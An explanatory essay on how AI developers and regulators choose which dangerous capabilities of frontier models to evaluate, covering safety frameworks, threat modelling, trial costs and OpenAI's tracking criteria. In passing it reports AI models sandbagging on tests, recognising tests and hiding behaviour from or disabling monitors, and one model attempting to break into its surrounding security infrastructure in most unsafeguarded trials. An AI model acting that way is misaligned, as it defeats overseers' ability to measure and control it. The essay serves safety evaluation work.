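# Choosing which dangerous AI capabilities to evaluate, and when unlikely ones may be left out

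## Capability evaluations and why evaluators must choose

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something, or help a person do something, that could cause severe harm. Evaluators mostly test large general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents. They mainly look for help with cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, and abilities that could let a model escape human control. These tests are needed because training a general-purpose model doesn't produce a list of what it has learned. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) points out that a developer can unintentionally train a model skilled in deception or weapons design. Evaluators therefore have to test for dangerous capabilities, and must first choose which ones to test for.

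Developers make much of that decision in their frontier safety frameworks, the policies that set out which severe risks they test for and how they respond to them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

### Capabilities and tendencies

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers push it as far as they can. Other tests measure what a model tends to do by default, which *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls propensity. A model can have dangerous capabilities without misaligned propensities, and the reverse is also possible. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of a model that obediently helps a malicious user. Such a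 model is dangerous without being misaligned. A model that breaks rules in an attempt to be helpful may be misaligned but quite harmless.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports both kinds of test on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. To measure capability, OpenAI used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried that the model had seen those flaws in its training data, so it built a second set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. To measure tendency, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and, as bait, a chance to break into the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving them. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break in in 56% of the tests run without OpenAI's usual safeguards. Astra never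 did. The more capable model was also better behaved, at least in that test, but its good behaviour is no reason to skip the capability test, since a malicious user can direct a model to carry out attacks it would not attempt on its own.

Elicitation is the effort that testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. It matters because a careless test of a strong model can produce the same score as a careful test of a weak one. OpenAI tries to approximate what a determined attacker could extract by testing with the highest system settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). It still treats any single round of testing as a lower bound, because people keep finding better techniques after release. A model may also underperform on purpose when it recognises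 a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

Grey and Segerie conclude that evaluations can confirm a capability but cannot definitively prove its absence. A model that fails a task in testing may still be able to complete it under other conditions.

### What a result triggers

A capability threshold is the level of a capability at which a developer requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before release. A model reaches Critical when it poses a meaningful risk of a kind of threat with no ready precedent. Safeguards must then be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model, and OpenAI commits to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical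 standard. Shevlane and colleagues had earlier described a wider range of responses, including changing the training method, training a smaller model, pausing a training run and withholding a model from release.

In August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity for its model Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation. By then it had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and it planned to limit the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first. On September 3, it released the model with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections.

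A Critical result therefore changes the terms of a release but need not prevent it. In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, another model at the Critical cyber level, to all its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users, with the protections it had built for Astra. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own example of Terra's work is entering invoices into accounting software. An ordinary office product had a dangerous capability, and OpenAI knew about it because cybersecurity was on its list of capabilities to evaluate.

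### What happens to a capability that nobody lists

OpenAI tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is the ability to speed up AI research. For each area, it maintains a threat model, which describes who or what causes the harm, what steps lead to it, and where the AI model contributes. It sets thresholds based on the threat model, measures the capability in every major release, and publishes the results.

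A capability outside the three tracked categories has no High or Critical level, so even an alarming test result would not automatically trigger the safeguards attached to those levels. Usually there is no result, because nobody has committed to running the test or reporting on it. OpenAI gives an intermediate status, the research category, to capabilities such as help with nuclear weapons that do not meet all five of its criteria for tracking. For these, it promises to work on threat models and tests, and to share summaries of its findings where feasible.

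A capability missing from one list may appear on another. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does not track harmful manipulation, but the company's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for it, as well as for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and for loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats these four domains as systemic risks.

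The biosecurity group SecureBio argues in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* that in biology a mistaken finding of "no danger" does far more harm than a false alarm, and that any finding of "no danger" is only as reliable as the elicitation behind it. Leaving a capability off the list can have the same practical effect as a finding of "no danger", but with no elicitation to support it.

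### Why evaluators cannot test for everything

Serious tests are too expensive for evaluators to run one for every dangerous capability. The best documented example is a laboratory trial of whether AI helps untrained people do the practical work of biology, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Over eight weeks, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model a workflow in genetics. The control group could use only the internet. The other group could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

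The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to a post by one of the researchers published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. It addressed only one threat model, a novice working in a laboratory. Testing whether AI helps teams of experts design something new would be considerably harder, because experts are harder to recruit than novices and success in original research is harder to define.

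SecureBio estimates that developing a benchmark, a fixed set of automatically run tasks, costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, compared with millions for a large human trial. But METR puts the cost of one leading biology benchmark, LAB-Bench, at $2.9 million, more than the trial itself. Once a benchmark exists, running it on a new model costs a fraction of what it cost to develop, whereas a trial needs new participants or at least new sessions. The METR post names skilled staff, not money, as the main obstacle to more trials. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports only a pilot study, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, yet warns that such studies can take months to plan and run.

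Capabilities also need to be tested in combination. A model that can both recognise a test and deceive its testers poses a problem that neither ability poses alone. Grey and Segerie note that the number of cases grows explosively as evaluators add dimensions. Ten capabilities give 45 pairs and 120 triples. No testing programme built on year-long trials could cover them all, so evaluators have to choose, and they may be tempted to drop whatever seems unlikely.

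### Three meanings of "unlikely"

"Unlikely" can refer to quite different things. It may mean that models do not have the capability and will not have it soon. It may mean that nobody would attempt the harm, or it may mean that an attempt would fail. Security analysts drew similar lines long before the current concern with AI. Henry Willis of RAND, in testimony to a congressional subcommittee in 2008, wrote that terrorism risk exists only where someone has both the capability and the intent to attack a vulnerable target. For AI, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, quote a formula by Wisakanto and colleagues that multiplies three probabilities. With "misuse" widened to "attempt", it reads:

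P(harm) = P(capability) × P(attempt | capability) × P(success | capability and attempt)

The vertical bar means "given that". The widening matters because harm can come from a malicious user or from the model acting without authorisation, as OpenAI recognises in its account of Astra. The formula gives only the probability of a harm, so a full estimate of risk requires multiplying that probability by the size of the harm.

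Take three hypothetical capabilities over the next two years, with invented numbers:

| Capability | A model has it | Attempt, given the capability | Success, given both | Probability of harm | The same, once a test has confirmed the capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.009 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.009 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.009 | 0.01 |

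Each harm has a probability of just under 1%, so all of them could be called unlikely. Models probably lack A but probably have B and C. Finding A in a test would therefore raise the probability of harm fifty-fold, to 45%, while finding B or C would barely change it, because the main uncertainty in those cases is about the attackers or the obstacles they would face. A low probability of harm is thus a poor reason not to test for A, since that test could change the estimate most. It is a better reason not to test for B and C, provided the low estimate can be trusted.

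The conditions in the formula also guard against the common mistake of using the number of past attempts to predict the number of future ones. Few people attempt what they believe they cannot do, and a new capability may change their minds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates "volume uplift", an increase in the number of attacks, from "efficacy uplift", an increase in the chance that an attack works. Enough attempts can make at least one success likely even when each attempt will probably fail. If each attempt has one chance in a thousand and attackers make a thousand independent attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

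Capability tests bear mainly on the first factor. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) calls capability scores proxies for hazard, not measures of real-world risk. Two biology studies illustrate the difference. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. In the 153-person trial, where participants had to carry out the work and not just describe it, AI made no significant difference to whether they completed the full set of core tasks. That result reflects models from mid-2025, and it may well understate what people could do with more practice, since METR reports that 40% of participants never uploaded an image to get help with a failing experiment.

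Evaluators also have to define the factors so that they don't overlap. To meet OpenAI's High threshold for biology, a model must give novices meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat, so the threshold already includes part of what "success" would otherwise cover. An evaluator who then lowers the risk estimate because novices tend to fail in the laboratory counts the same obstacle twice.

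### Impossible, possible and plausible

Some imagined capabilities are impossible because a known law of nature forbids them. For example, no model will help anyone send a signal faster than light, so the first factor in the formula is zero, or as close to zero as our certainty about the physics allows.

Other capabilities are physically possible, but nobody knows how to achieve them. One example, from Shevlane and colleagues' 2023 list of dangerous capabilities, is making scientific discoveries that enable novel weapons. Nobody can describe the steps of a discovery before it is made, so an evaluator cannot write a detailed threat model for it and will struggle to design a test or quantify the first factor.

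Other capabilities have a known route to harm. Human experts find unknown software flaws and exploit them, so evaluators could describe that work step by step and test for it before any model could do it. OpenAI uses "plausible" in a similar sense, requiring an identifiable causal pathway to severe harm that frontier AI enables. This requirement does not involve probability. The route to a nuclear weapon is well known in outline, but CSIS observes that AI cannot give an ordinary user enriched uranium or specialised facilities. The harm is therefore plausible but very unlikely for that user. The estimate would be different for a state with a civilian nuclear industry using the same model.

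Evaluators lose nothing by leaving truly impossible capabilities off their lists. But people often call a capability impossible when they mean that they cannot see how it would be done, and a person or a model may later find a way. It is harder to decide which physically possible capabilities evaluators may also leave out, and on what grounds. Possible grounds are that models probably lack the capability, that nobody would use it, that the attempt would fail, that nobody can yet describe how it would work, or that the testers' time is better spent elsewhere.

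## How candidate capabilities are gathered

Evaluators gather candidate capabilities from published lists, legal requirements, threat modelling, expert opinion, incident reports and open-ended testing of the models. If a capability doesn't come up in any of these, it goes untested without anyone having judged it unlikely.

### Published lists

The quickest way to build a list of candidate capabilities is to start from an existing one. In May 2023 Shevlane and colleagues published a table of nine dangerous capabilities, which they called non-exhaustive. The 21 authors included academics and staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They do not report using a systematic search or a vote to choose the capabilities. They thank the participants in two events that February, an online discussion of the paper and a one-day workshop on dangerous-capability evaluations, so the table probably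 reflects the concerns of a fairly small group of specialists at the time.

The authors are more explicit about what they left out. They omitted abilities that are useful for almost everything, such as browsing the internet and understanding text, though they accepted that these could contribute to harm. They also excluded structural risks, which depend heavily on how AI interacts with social and economic forces, and the risk that a model does an important job badly.

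Few tests for the nine capabilities existed then. ARC Evals (later METR) had tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. OpenAI and its outside testers had tried GPT-4 on cyber operations and on buying certain chemicals. Google DeepMind was working on tests of manipulation, including a game in which the model must get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word.

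Developers now cover most of the list, often under other names. The table below compares it with three frameworks: OpenAI's, version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026), and Google DeepMind's. The description of Google DeepMind's framework comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the non-profit SaferAI.

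| Capability in the 2023 list | What it covers | Where it appears now |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Finding and exploiting software flaws, evading detection | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta |
| Weapons acquisition | Gaining access to existing weapons or helping to build new ones | All three for chemical and biological weapons; Google DeepMind also for radiological and nuclear |
| AI development | Building AI systems, or speeding up the people who do | All three |
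| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing people's beliefs, or getting them to act against their principles | Google DeepMind; OpenAI in its separate governance framework |
| Deception | Telling believable lies and keeping track of them | In part: OpenAI studies sandbagging; Meta tests whether a model can behave differently when it detects a test or a monitor |
| Situational awareness | Knowing that it is a model, and whether it is in training, testing or use | Meta, as the ability to recognise tests and monitors |
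| Long-horizon planning | Carrying out and adapting plans with many steps | OpenAI studies long-range autonomy; Meta uses software tasks that take a professional two hours or more |
| Self-proliferation | Escaping, earning money and running other AI systems | OpenAI studies autonomous replication; Meta lists it as an emerging threat |
| Political strategy | Planning how to gain and use political influence | No category of its own |

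Only political strategy has no clear successor. It overlaps with manipulation, but planning a campaign among several rival parties takes more than the ability to persuade one person.

Twelve similar lists may contain little more information than one, because the developers may not have compiled them independently. The 2023 paper had contributors from three of the companies that later wrote frameworks. Of the twelve developers in the SaferAI study, nine monitor only two to four areas of risk, and mostly the same ones. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* sets out what the twelve frameworks share, which helps developers write their own but also makes copying easy. An evaluator who borrows from these lists will pick up the dangers that specialists already discuss but miss any that specialists have overlooked.

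### Legal requirements

A legal requirement can put a capability on the list even if the developer thinks it unlikely. The European Union's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) has a Safety and Security chapter for providers of models that pose systemic risk. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

Risks reach a signatory's list by two routes. Four of them are there from the start, whatever the model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, describes them as follows:

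- Cyber offence means enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk means enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for malicious people to design, acquire or use such weapons.
- Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
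- Harmful manipulation means enabling someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

In the other route, each signatory compiles its own list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives major accidents, threats to critical sectors and harm to democratic processes as examples. METR's template adds the concentration of power and the welfare of non-human beings. A developer following the template would look for such risks in information that doesn't depend on its own model, its monitoring and incident data, and reports from regulators and research institutes. It would then select the risks that stem from the model's advanced capabilities and could have a significant impact at scale.

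None of these selection tests depends on how probable the risk is. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk refers to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", and an effect can be reasonably foreseeable without being likely. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers first identify the risks, then estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and then decide whether it is acceptable.

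Signatories to the Code also recognise that they will often need state-of-the-art methods "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" by less advanced ones. Testing alone can't conclusively rule out a risk. But this clause covers how thoroughly developers must assess and manage risks already on the list, and gives no guidance on which further risks to look for.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, works from a definition of harm. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct by the model:

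- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A harm can be foreseeable without being probable. People insure against house fires because they are foreseeable, even though a particular house probably won't burn this year. "Material" may exclude trivial risks, but the definition gives no probability below which a risk stops being material. A developer therefore could not remove a capability from its list merely by showing that the harm is unlikely. It would have a better argument if nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm. This is the definition's main weakness as a source of candidates, because it gives developers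 little reason to search for dangers that nobody has described.

The harm figures matter as much as the wording on likelihood. Shevlane and colleagues had in mind tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is also far above California's. A capability that could kill 200 people falls below both, but it could count as catastrophic in California. But California's single-incident condition may exclude harm that is large only in total. If a model helped criminals steal $2 billion from 100,000 people in separate frauds, it is doubtful whether the frauds would count as one incident.

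Lawmakers may yet give developers a fixed list of risks to test for. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of policy proposals, would require developers to test for a defined set of catastrophic risks and answer to a government agency with the power to act on the results. Officials can easily check whether a developer has tested for everything on a list, but the list will go out of date unless somebody is responsible for adding to it. The EU's open search avoids that problem but depends on how thoroughly each developer searches.

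### Threat modelling, or working backwards from the harm

Meta first names a catastrophic outcome, then describes one or more threat scenarios, which are series of events that could bring the outcome about. It then identifies the enabling capabilities a model would need to contribute substantially to a scenario. Meta starts with outcomes because the ones it wants to prevent change more slowly than what models can do.

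One of the outcomes in Meta's current framework is large-scale casualties or significant financial loss from fraud, extortion and scams. In this scenario, AI would expand schemes such as "pig butchering", in which criminals win a victim's trust over weeks or months before taking their money. It would automate much of the work, from choosing victims and writing messages to evading platforms' defences and moving the money. The scenario counts only if AI would make this significantly cheaper or faster than criminals could manage without frontier AI.

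Meta commits to studying the current fraud landscape with internal and external experts, finding the largest bottlenecks that AI could remove, and building an evaluation with a threshold for each. One bottleneck for criminals today is moving the money, which takes people. The corresponding capability is running long chains of bank accounts, payment accounts and cryptocurrency wallets while adapting to anti-money-laundering controls. Another bottleneck is maintaining enough false identities, and the corresponding capability is creating and managing tens of thousands of realistic social media and financial accounts with minimal human help.

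Managing accounts and moving money are ordinary office work, so an evaluator who began with a list of alarming abilities would probably not think of them. The great advantage of working backwards is that it identifies such capabilities, which become candidates only when someone starts with the fraud and asks what limits it.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), from the evaluation company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), starts with the decision that the test will inform. In its main example, an official must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system that might help ordinary software developers attack critical infrastructure. The official is concerned only with the next year and with infrastructure in one jurisdiction, so a nuclear scenario is unnecessary if there are no nuclear plants there. The example then narrows to developers who already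 work at the facilities. They can program and know their workplace, so help with general programming or with researching the target from outside would make little difference to them. They may lack the ability to move from one computer to others across the network, so the paper selects that capability. It suggests as a possible threshold that the model can do this with a high probability of evading standard security software.

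The method produces a short, testable list, but the list can miss important capabilities if the assumptions behind it are wrong. If an outsider attacks instead, help with researching the target could be crucial, and nobody will have tested for it. Gekker and colleagues accept that defining every threat model in advance is often unfeasible, and recommend refining the models as the tests develop. In an earlier guide, *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites*, Irregular advises starting with the capabilities that are bottlenecks or have the most impact, even when the eventual aim is to be comprehensive. This is a sensible way to begin, but an evaluator who runs out of time will have dropped the less obvious capabilities.

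Working backwards also requires someone to describe the catastrophe, which is often impossible for loss of control. Meta acknowledges that many of the possible harms may not be reasonably foreseeable, so it asks which safeguards would have to fail before they could occur. It chose the ability to understand a model before deploying it and the ability to monitor the model while it runs. From these it derives capabilities such as recognising a test, hiding behaviour from a monitor and disabling the monitor. This method doesn't require a description of the catastrophe, but Meta has to assume that if people lose control of an AI system, catastrophic harm will eventually follow, and it does not explain how.

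Some gaps remain wherever the analyst starts. Shevlane and colleagues warn that highly capable models could find creative strategies that nobody anticipated. A threat model built around the steps human criminals take today will miss an AI model that doesn't need those steps. Meta also acknowledges in a footnote that "unknown unknowns" are always possible.

### Expert elicitation

Threat modellers rely heavily on experts. Meta holds workshops with experts, including some from outside the company, to identify new catastrophic outcomes and scenarios, and then designs tests for them. For some kinds of risk, the participants must include government officials because only they have the necessary knowledge.

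Domain experts know things that are hard to find in print. A fraud investigator knows which part of a scam needs the most staff, and a laboratory scientist knows at which step beginners usually fail. The backward method relies on knowing these bottlenecks. But these experts know how people do the work, and may have little idea what an AI model could do instead. AI researchers may not know which steps are difficult, so a workshop with both groups will probably produce a better list than one with a single group.

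The capabilities experts suggest also depend on the question they are asked. Asking which step an attacker would most like help with would produce more candidates than asking whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Shevlane and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 36% of AI researchers thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, but an evaluator can't derive a test from that result.

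Meta reports that experts also disagree considerably about how and when AI capabilities will develop. This disagreement makes forecasting harder, but it is useful when gathering candidates, since recording one person's odd suggestion takes almost no effort. An organiser who keeps only the suggestions that most participants endorse has already filtered the list, and will tend to drop the improbable ones first. Shevlane and colleagues do not say how they handled minority views when they drew up their list of nine capabilities.

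### Incident reports

Evaluators can find candidate capabilities in incident reports without having to imagine them first. If a model has already done something harmful, or nearly did, they know the capability exists and have at least one example of how it can cause harm. Meta includes serious incidents, near misses and user feedback among the inputs to its threat modelling. Shevlane and colleagues recommend that developers monitor models after release, design new evaluations based on what they see, and share worrying evaluation results so that other developers can avoid training similar systems.

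Users discover capabilities that developers miss, partly because there are many more users than developers. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed that it performed much better on some tasks when prompted to reason step by step. That discovery was harmless, but people could also discover a dangerous capability in a model already in wide use.

The drawback of relying on incidents is that evaluators learn of a danger only after something has gone wrong. Stelling and colleagues point out that other high-risk industries developed their safety practices by learning from accidents, and argue that this may not be good enough for AI, where some harms could be global or irreversible. Near misses help if somebody notices and reports them. Incidents also come from models already in use, so they may reveal little about what the next model will add. The first misuse of a new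 capability will have no precedent in the records, so a lack of recorded incidents should not reassure evaluators.

Many developers would have trouble using this source. In the SaferAI study, nine of the twelve frameworks scored 10% or less on monitoring for novel risks after deployment.

### Open-ended testing, or working forwards from the model

Evaluators can also find candidate capabilities through open-ended testing. They explore what a new model does without looking for a particular dangerous capability, then consider what harm could follow from anything surprising. METR's template includes such testing to discover unexpected behaviours and properties.

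A simpler method is to look for further abilities once one has been observed. Meta does not run a fixed set of evaluations on every model. Once a model reaches a certain standard in coding, for example, Meta would typically test what it could do in a cyberattack. It also runs threat-modelling exercises to work out whether models with new capabilities may pose novel risks.

Working forwards can reveal capabilities that nobody would have found by working backwards from a known catastrophe, but it is much worse at showing which of them matter. If testers noticed that a new model could run thousands of customer accounts for an online shop, they would probably record this as a commercial strength. Only someone who had already thought through the fraud scenario would see that the same ability removes one of the criminals' main bottlenecks. Testers are more likely to interpret an unexpected capability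 correctly when it falls in a familiar area. OpenAI, for example, already had a cybersecurity category for GPT-6 Astra's unexpected use of unknown software flaws.

The two directions therefore work best together, with each surprising ability prompting new threat modelling. However, forward testing can reveal only the abilities that testers manage to elicit, and because they have no particular capability in mind, they don't know which tools or prompts would bring it out.

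By 2025, developers had committed to very little searching for new kinds of risk. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether the developer had a process for identifying new kinds of risk, such as open-ended red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model produce harmful results. All twelve scored between 0 and 10% on this criterion. On SaferAI's scale, 0% means the framework doesn't mention the matter and 10% means it barely acknowledges it. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 indicated that red teaming might reveal novel risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it may test for "emerging risks". None described an explicit effort to discover categories of risk that nobody had identified.

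This finding covers only what developers' documents promise, and developers may do more in practice. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in research published in 2022, but SaferAI counted only what was in the frameworks because it could not tell whether the practice had continued. The scoring also involves judgement, as Stelling and colleagues admit. Still, a uniform result at the bottom of the scale is hard to explain by strict scoring, and when a release date is close, a developer can quietly drop a practice it has not promised.

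Of the frameworks revised in 2026, only Meta's can be compared in detail with its earlier version, the Frontier AI Framework, and it has changed somewhat. The new version adds loss of control as a full risk domain and names outcomes that Meta considers worth investigating but can't yet test rigorously, such as a model directing swarms of drones to injure people. Meta says its expert workshops aim to identify new catastrophic outcomes, which is the kind of intention SaferAI was looking for. Novel catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity Meta cannot estimate can also contribute to a "critical" rating, the highest in the framework, if a model uniquely enables a threat scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment.

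But Meta does not specify how often it will hold these periodic workshops or what format they will take. The workshops look for risks through discussion, and Meta does not commit to open-ended testing of the model for capabilities outside its scenarios. The revision expanded the list of dangers more than the methods for discovering them. Anthropic also replaced its framework in February 2026, after SaferAI's assessment had closed, so the 2025 scores don't apply to its current commitments.

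Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, on the first model the company released under its new framework, covers the three established domains of chemical and biological risk, cybersecurity, and loss of control. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* also follows the framework's domains. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta accepts that no evaluation is exhaustive and says it therefore uses automated systems to watch live traffic for unexpected issues. Those systems may well catch something that nobody put on the list, but only after the public has started using the model.

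## The criteria that decide which candidates are tested

After gathering its candidates, a developer has to decide which ones to test for in every major model. OpenAI has published the most detailed rules for that decision. Under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, OpenAI tracks a capability if it creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria: the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable.

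OpenAI plans to replace these rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company announced the rewrite on August 18, 2026, because the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI still used the existing framework to rate Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, and it doesn't appear to have published a version 3 since.

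OpenAI also applies the five criteria only as part of what it calls a holistic risk assessment. It first determines whether a capability presents a "real risk" of severe harm, and then "may" decide to monitor it. OpenAI does not define "real", so a reviewer who thinks a harm is too unlikely to be worth monitoring could drop it before anyone has applied the criteria.

### Plausible

The "plausible" criterion requires an identifiable causal pathway to severe harm but no minimum probability, so a pathway with a one-in-a-million chance of causing such harm meets it. OpenAI notes that harms that have never happened may still call for significant safeguards.

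The criterion removes dangers for which nobody can explain a pathway to harm. OpenAI doesn't say how detailed the pathway has to be, which affects how many candidates are removed. Almost any candidate will pass if an outline is enough, such as a model inventing a new weapon and somebody building it, but reviewers who want every step will reject anything that depends on an undiscovered technique.

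Asking for more detail doesn't make the surviving candidates more likely. If a pathway has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of working if the previous ones did, the whole pathway works about 35% of the time. A vaguer description that covers many routes to the same harm could be far more probable, even though the ten-step version looks like better analysis.

Reviewers may also read "plausible" in its everyday sense, which is closer to "reasonably likely". If they exclude a candidate because the attack sounds far-fetched, they are applying a rule that OpenAI has not written.

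### Measurable

A capability is measurable if OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely track the potential for severe harm. Unlike the other four criteria, which concern the danger, this one concerns the state of testing. A capability can fail this criterion because nobody has invented a good test, because a good test would need secret information, or because the harm would appear only after years of use.

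The rule is sensible because OpenAI ties safeguards to test results, and without a test there is nothing to tie them to. But the rule can also keep a danger untested for a long time, since a developer has less reason to pay for a test of something it does not track. OpenAI's wording is somewhat flexible, since the company must be able to construct a test but need not have one yet. The company's shorter announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), sounds stricter because it describes the tracked categories as areas that already have mature evaluations.

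OpenAI does list one risk that it cannot yet measure well. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, includes harmful manipulation, although OpenAI admits there that it is in the early stages of working out how to assess that risk. A developer could also choose to list a risk before it has tests for it, even if no law required it to.

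A capability can also be on the list but get few tests of its own. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons as one category, but it prioritizes biological tests because it considers biological threats more severe. It also uses the results of those tests as indicators of chemical capabilities. This approach saves money, but it would fail if a model were much better at chemistry than at biology.

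Even a measurable capability may be measured too late. One sign of OpenAI's Critical level in AI self-improvement is that a model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks) and keeps this up for several months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, points out that at least three generations, and probably four or more, would have passed before anyone could confirm this, because each new model would speed up work on the next. OpenAI also has an earlier sign, a research agent better than any human scientist, and Mowshowitz accepts that the slower one is a backstop. But a developer relying on the slower sign would learn of the danger long after it could have acted.

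### Severe

Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A capability qualifies if even one plausible threat model reaches this level. Most crimes and accidents fall below it. OpenAI chose a high threshold so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it handles many smaller harms through other safety work.

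OpenAI does not weigh severity against probability at this stage, which produces some odd results. Suppose one capability would almost certainly lead to an accident that kills 500 people, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to an attack that kills 5,000. Only the attack is severe enough to track, even though the expected number of deaths is about 500 for the accident and 0.05 for the attack. This is reassuring for anyone worried that developers discard improbable dangers, but it also means that a near-certain accident killing hundreds of people can be left out.

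OpenAI also doesn't explain how to add up separate incidents. If each ransomware attack costs its victim $10 million, criminals would need 20,000 successful attacks to do $200 billion of damage. OpenAI seems willing to count such totals, since one of the dangers it associates with the High level in its cyber category is a large increase in the volume of existing attacks.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses a much lower bar, close to California's, so a capability can meet it without meeting the bar in the *Preparedness Framework*. When it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as still "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, so the higher bar still determines which capabilities it tracks.

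### Net new, and the question of marginal risk

A harm is net new if people could not cause it, as described, with existing tools and without frontier AI. OpenAI gives tools available in 2021 as an example of existing tools. The description includes the scale of the harm, who causes it and the resources they need, so an old kind of harm can still qualify. For example, governments made biological weapons long before 2021, but an untrained person could not, so a model that let an untrained person make them would create a net new risk.

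The net-new criterion is meant to exclude capabilities that add nothing to what an attacker could already do, such as repeating instructions from a textbook. It works only if reviewers describe the harm at the right level of detail. For example, "someone releases a biological weapon" is not net new, but "a person with basic technical training releases one for a few thousand dollars" probably is. Reviewers can make almost any harm net new by describing the actor and budget narrowly enough, or exclude almost any harm by describing it broadly.

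The fixed date keeps small increases in danger from adding up unnoticed. Suppose a novice using 2021 tools has a 1% chance of making a weapon, and each of the next five models adds two percentage points (these numbers are invented). A developer that compared each model only with the previous one would find a small increase every time and might never act. Comparing the fifth model with 2021 tools would show that the chance had risen from 1% to 11%.

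But an experiment run today can't fully recreate the conditions of 2021. In the 153-person laboratory trial described earlier, the control group used the internet as it stood during the trial, which included several more years of published material. This kind of comparison measures what AI adds to present resources, which may be less than the full change since 2021. Other tools have changed too. If laboratory equipment has become cheaper, a strict comparison with 2021 will wrongly attribute some of that improvement to AI, though this errs on the side of caution.

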